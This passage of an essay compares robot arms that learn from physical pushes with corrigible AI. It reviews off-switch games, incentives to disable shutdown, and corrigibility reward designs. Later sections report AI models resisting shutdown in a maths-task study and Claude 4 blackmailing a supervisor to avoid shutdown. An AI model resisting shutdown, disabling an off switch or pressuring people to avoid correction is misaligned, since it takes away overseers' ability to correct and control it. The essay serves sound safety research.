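| Policy steering | Robot generates a different movement | No change |
| ARC | Arm moves as the person directs | New residual, after practice with a reward |
| Compliant Residual DAgger | Arm yields to the push | New residual, after one round of training |
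| MILE | Person controls the arm | New policy, after each round of runs |

With the last three, a person who sees her mug travelling too high can lower it herself, but the robot doesn't learn from the correction until the trip is over.

### An objective or a policy

With an explicit objective, one push can change the robot's behavior in new situations, such as at the second table in the earlier mug example, and a designer can read the new weight to see what the robot learned. A policy trained on the same correction learns to move lower when its camera images look similar to those from the correction, but it is hard to tell in advance whether the second table looks similar enough.

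Experiments on learned rewards partly support this argument. In *BC-IRL* (2023), robots that faced new starting positions and goals typically did better when they trained a new policy from a learned reward than when they reused the old policy. *DrS* (2024) recommends keeping a learned reward so that a robot can retrain when the physics of its task changes. But this retraining takes far longer than a push, and rewards learned by neural networks, including the one that Mehta and Losey trained partly on corrections, are much harder to read than a short list of weights.

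The argument for policies is that many tasks have no convenient list of features. With an explicit objective for threading a belt, someone would have to define features for the belt's tension and alignment, and the planner would have to predict what happens when the belt touches the pulley. Xu and colleagues' robot instead learned from 50 correction episodes to slide along the pulley until it found the slot. The experiments with online weight updates mostly involved carrying a cup through open space, where two or three features were enough.

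The methods also interpret corrections differently. The online weight update treats a push as evidence of what the person wants. ARC already has a reward and uses corrections to guide its search for better ways to earn it. This suits a marker that keeps missing its groove, because the person and the robot have the same goal. But if someone lowers a mug for fear it will break, and the reward depends only on whether the mug arrives, ARC's reward doesn't favor keeping the mug low. Practice could even teach the robot to lift it again.

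## Robot arms as a small model of correctable AI

In the mug example, a machine with the wrong objective gives way when a person pushes it, and changes its objective. Many people who worry about advanced AI would like much more powerful systems to respond to correction like this. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, who call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite rational agents' default incentives to resist. A system that judges outcomes by its current objective will usually expect a worse score if someone switches it off or gives it a different objective.

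The arm seems to lack this incentive. Whether that makes it a useful model of corrigible AI depends on why it gives way.

### What the roboticists claimed

Losey and colleagues make no claims about AI risk. Their article's link to the subject is a footnote in which they describe the most general formulation of their problem as a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game. They suggest that robots could learn from other kinds of human action in the same way, but they don't extend this to machines that might resist correction. *Anca Dragan Publishes "Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction"* (2017), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, only repeats the original paper's abstract.

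Dragan co-wrote both the arm papers and the main papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, off switches and robot obedience, so it is natural to compare the robot arms with correctable AI. But the comparison is an inference from shared mathematics, and none of the arm experiments tested it.

### A game with one reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a game as a definition of aligning a machine's values with a person's. A person and a robot both act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward's parameters, θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. The robot should help satisfy her desires without adopting them. If she wants coffee in the morning, it should try to get her coffee without wanting any itself.

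The person and the robot share a reward, so the person has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, she first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But the robot might take this as a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04. A robot that infers she has little preference then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

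A robot that solved the game would also account for a person exaggerating a push to make her point, but the arm's update treats the full push as the correction she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies for the game reduces to solving a single POMDP, in which the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ. That solution assumes the two players can coordinate perfectly beforehand. Losey and colleagues' POMDP is simpler because it assumes a fixed model of how the person behaves, which suits a robot whose user doesn't know the game.

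### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same framework to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise her reward but is unsure what the action is worth to her.

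Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the robot exactly when the action is bad. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

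This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 1. A robot that treats someone pressing the off switch as a random event therefore has no reason to keep the switch working.

The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if her error rate is below |
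|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never pays |

In this example, the robot defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a rational person never lowers the expected reward, and raises it whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses expected reward by deferring to anyone less reliable. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

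Designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In simulations, the loss of usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

A robot that is uncertain about what a person wants may still not defer to them. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. Neth also points out that the theorem needs an agent that values information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to learn, because what it learns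 could mislead it.

### Why the arm gives way

The arm yields when a person pushes it, even though it keeps a single best estimate of θ and plans as if that estimate were certainly right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. By this reasoning, the arm should not defer to anyone.

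The arm yields because of its controller. The spring and damper respond to a 20-newton push the same way whether the weight on closeness to the table is 0 or 5, and the planner can't alter the spring's stiffness. The push also changes the weights, and no earlier step determines whether the arm learns from it.

The arm's planner also has no reason to prevent a push or provoke one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if nobody presses the button will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The theorem requires the agent to predict what it will get in each case. The arm doesn't do this under the QMDP approximation, because it plans each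 trip as if nobody will touch it.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach ignorance, because the agent behaves as if it will never be interrupted. It distinguishes this from indifference, where designers adjust the reward so that the agent loses nothing by being interrupted, and from the uncertainty in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The arm learns from corrections much as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning suggests, but it lets people make them because it ignores the possibility of interruption and has a soft controller.

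A better planner could lose this property. Suppose the arm could take a path worth 5 under its current weights, but predicted that the person would push it, at an effort cost of 1. Another path is worth 4.5 and is out of her reach. An arm that counted only the cost of the push would value the first path at 4, so it would choose the second and avoid being corrected. It would choose the first only if it expected to gain more than 0.5 from the push's effects, including what it would learn. The full POMDP accounts for all of this, but it gives the right answer only if the robot's model of the person is good. Losey and colleagues left future pushes out of the plan, which also removed a possible reason for the robot to avoid them.

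The arm also starts moving without first proposing an action and waiting for a response, so the person has to notice a problem in time to correct it. People in the Yale studies often noticed late or not at all.

### Obeying the push or serving the person

A robot that always obeys can't do better than the orders it receives. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that a robot with a correct model of a person can do better if her orders are sometimes mistaken, by inferring her preferences from her orders and acting on those, even when that means disobeying. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best by the person's own standards.

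The result depends on the model being right. When the simulated robot's model lacked features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. Irrelevant extra features did less harm because they made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. They also suggest a test in which the robot always obeys the first several orders and checks whether its model fits them. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying.

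When a person pushes the arm, the controller gives way, but afterwards the planner follows the objective. In the coactive learning example, the user lowered the mug partway, to a path with a closeness count of 2.5 and a travel count of 1.2. Both counts are exactly halfway between those of the direct path and the low one, so no weights can make her path better than both. She can hold the arm on that path, but she can't teach the arm to prefer it. Milli and colleagues found the same limit on orders. A robot that acts on inferred preferences won't follow an order that none of its possible objectives would favour.

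Their concern therefore applies only partly to the arm. Its planner can disobey, but a person standing beside it can overrule the planner by holding on to the arm. A person has no equivalent way to overrule a system that decides for itself whether to carry out an order.

### When the objective contains a bug

The off-switch theorem assumes that the right objective is among those the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programming error breaks this assumption. In its game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it score the bad outcome as +54. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, this robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about her preferences. The person therefore loses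 50 in 5% of games, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5, while the other 95% of games add at most 1.45 to it.

Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the same error leads it to continue. Carey also considers a robot with a built-in override that always carries out the order. The person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which gives her an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which nobody can shut it down, it takes that route and the losses return.

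Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown causes other problems. If the reward is large, the working robots shut down too, and nothing gets done. Carey also tries a reward equal to whatever the robot would have earned by continuing. This works if avoiding the shutdown point leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot gains even slightly by avoiding it.

He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough to verify and should work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot should have no incentive to remove it and some incentive to keep it.

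The arm's controller comes close to this. Suppose a sign error in the learning rule makes a downward push lower the weight on closeness from 0 to −0.30 instead of raising it to 0.30. With the numbers from the earlier example, the planned closeness count falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so the arm tries to carry the mug even higher. The spring pulls up harder, but the person can still hold the mug down.

The arm has no incentive to keep its controller soft. If a designer later let the planner set the controller's stiffness so that the arm could follow its paths more accurately, the planner would probably increase the stiffness. The arm would then be harder to correct, even though nothing in its objective is about resisting people.

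### When the robot has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot's incentive to defer disappears as it becomes certain about what people want. Critics can fairly object that uncertainty therefore keeps a robot safe only while it is still learning.

If the robot has learned the right objective, losing this incentive may do little harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note one exception, when the person has information about the world that the robot lacks. The more serious danger is a robot that has become certain of the wrong objective. *Human Control* (2023) points out that these agents may ignore instructions if their prior is inaccurate, so they can resist correction of the errors that most need it. A robot can become certain of the wrong objective in this way if it has no feature for the reason behind a person's pushes.

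The arm never stops learning, because its learning rate stays the same no matter how much evidence it has. An arm that used Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter and assumed that preferences never drift would become harder to teach over time. But both arms would still yield to the person's hand, however certain their estimates were.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limit of their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn her preferences some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide whether to act.

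### What a powerful system could do that the arm can't

The arm has no means of resisting correction, which is its biggest difference from the systems that worry safety researchers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a corrigible superintelligence as one that accepts constraints it could overcome. If it accepts them because it values doing so, designers still have to give it that value, which is the original alignment problem. The arm's behaviour is therefore no evidence about what a system that could resist would do.

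The arm also has no important information that the person lacks. She can see how high the mug is and judge for herself whether to push. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that an AI with private information may have no incentive to defer, even if it shares the person's goals and she is perfectly rational. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

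| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, which earns 1.75. This is best because the 1.0 code can do little damage, and because she now knows the assistant has the 2.0 code whenever it asks.

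Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or giving the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less. The mug example has nothing like this, but an AI that writes code or manages accounts will often have information its user lacks.

The analogy is more useful for showing how a system that fully accepts correction can still learn the wrong lesson from it. The arm does this when it mistakes an accidental tilt for a preference, or when it has no feature that represents the person's reason for the correction. These failures don't depend on the machine being weak, and a more capable system could act on the wrong lesson in many more places before anyone noticed.

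### Rewarding acceptance directly

Some recent proposals reward the system for accepting correction, whatever it believes about people's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. It weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the off-switch example, the task is worth between −10 and 10, so a bonus of more than 20 for deferring would be enough. The robot would then defer even if it were certain the task was worth +10, but it would also defer to the toddler.

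Nayebi also proved that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a certain class of problems. The result is less surprising given that, in those problems, the agent can replace its own reward with a larger one, and the reward wrongly scores some catastrophes as good. Nayebi's result that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent is more useful for the comparison with the arm. A machine that would accept any correction can still do harm if nobody corrects it. Nayebi's guarantee of a net benefit therefore assumes a vigilant person who switches the system off whenever she expects it to do more harm than good.

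*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the reward so that an agent never gains by refusing an update. In its gridworld test, an agent earns 32 points for reaching a goal, discounted by 5% for each step. Five steps from the goal, it would expect about 24.8 points if it refused to shut down. The method gives it that amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus 8 points for accepting. The agent also ignores rewards after its current choice, so it has no reason to cause or prevent future shutdown requests. The arm's planner similarly ignores future pushes, although the arm gets no reward for yielding to one.

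These designs require someone to build the right reward into the system, and it is unclear whether ordinary training pushes AI models towards corrigibility or away from it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the disagreement and states that no result yet settles it. Paul Christiano argues that a system trained to be somewhat corrigible will tend to correct its remaining faults and become more corrigible. Joe Carlsmith examines the possibility that training instead produces systems that scheme to protect their goals, and leaves the question open.

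### Do current AI models accept correction?

In the most comprehensive study of AI shutdown that Thorstad found, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen.

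Thorstad concludes that the study is weak evidence for catastrophic risk, since it covers one harmless task and most of the resistance came from one model. That seems right about this study. The models had a task to finish and an unclear request to stop, so some of the resistance was probably confusion about priorities. He also cites an experiment with fictional emails in which Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. All of these models are now old, and good behaviour in a simple test would not show how a newer model behaves when it has more to lose from a correction.

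The maths test also differs from the arm because whether the shutdown happened depended on what the model did, so the experimenters had to rely on clearer wording to get it to comply. The person beside the arm can move it without first getting the planner to comply. An AI model has a comparable safeguard only if its operators can stop it in a way it can't interfere with.
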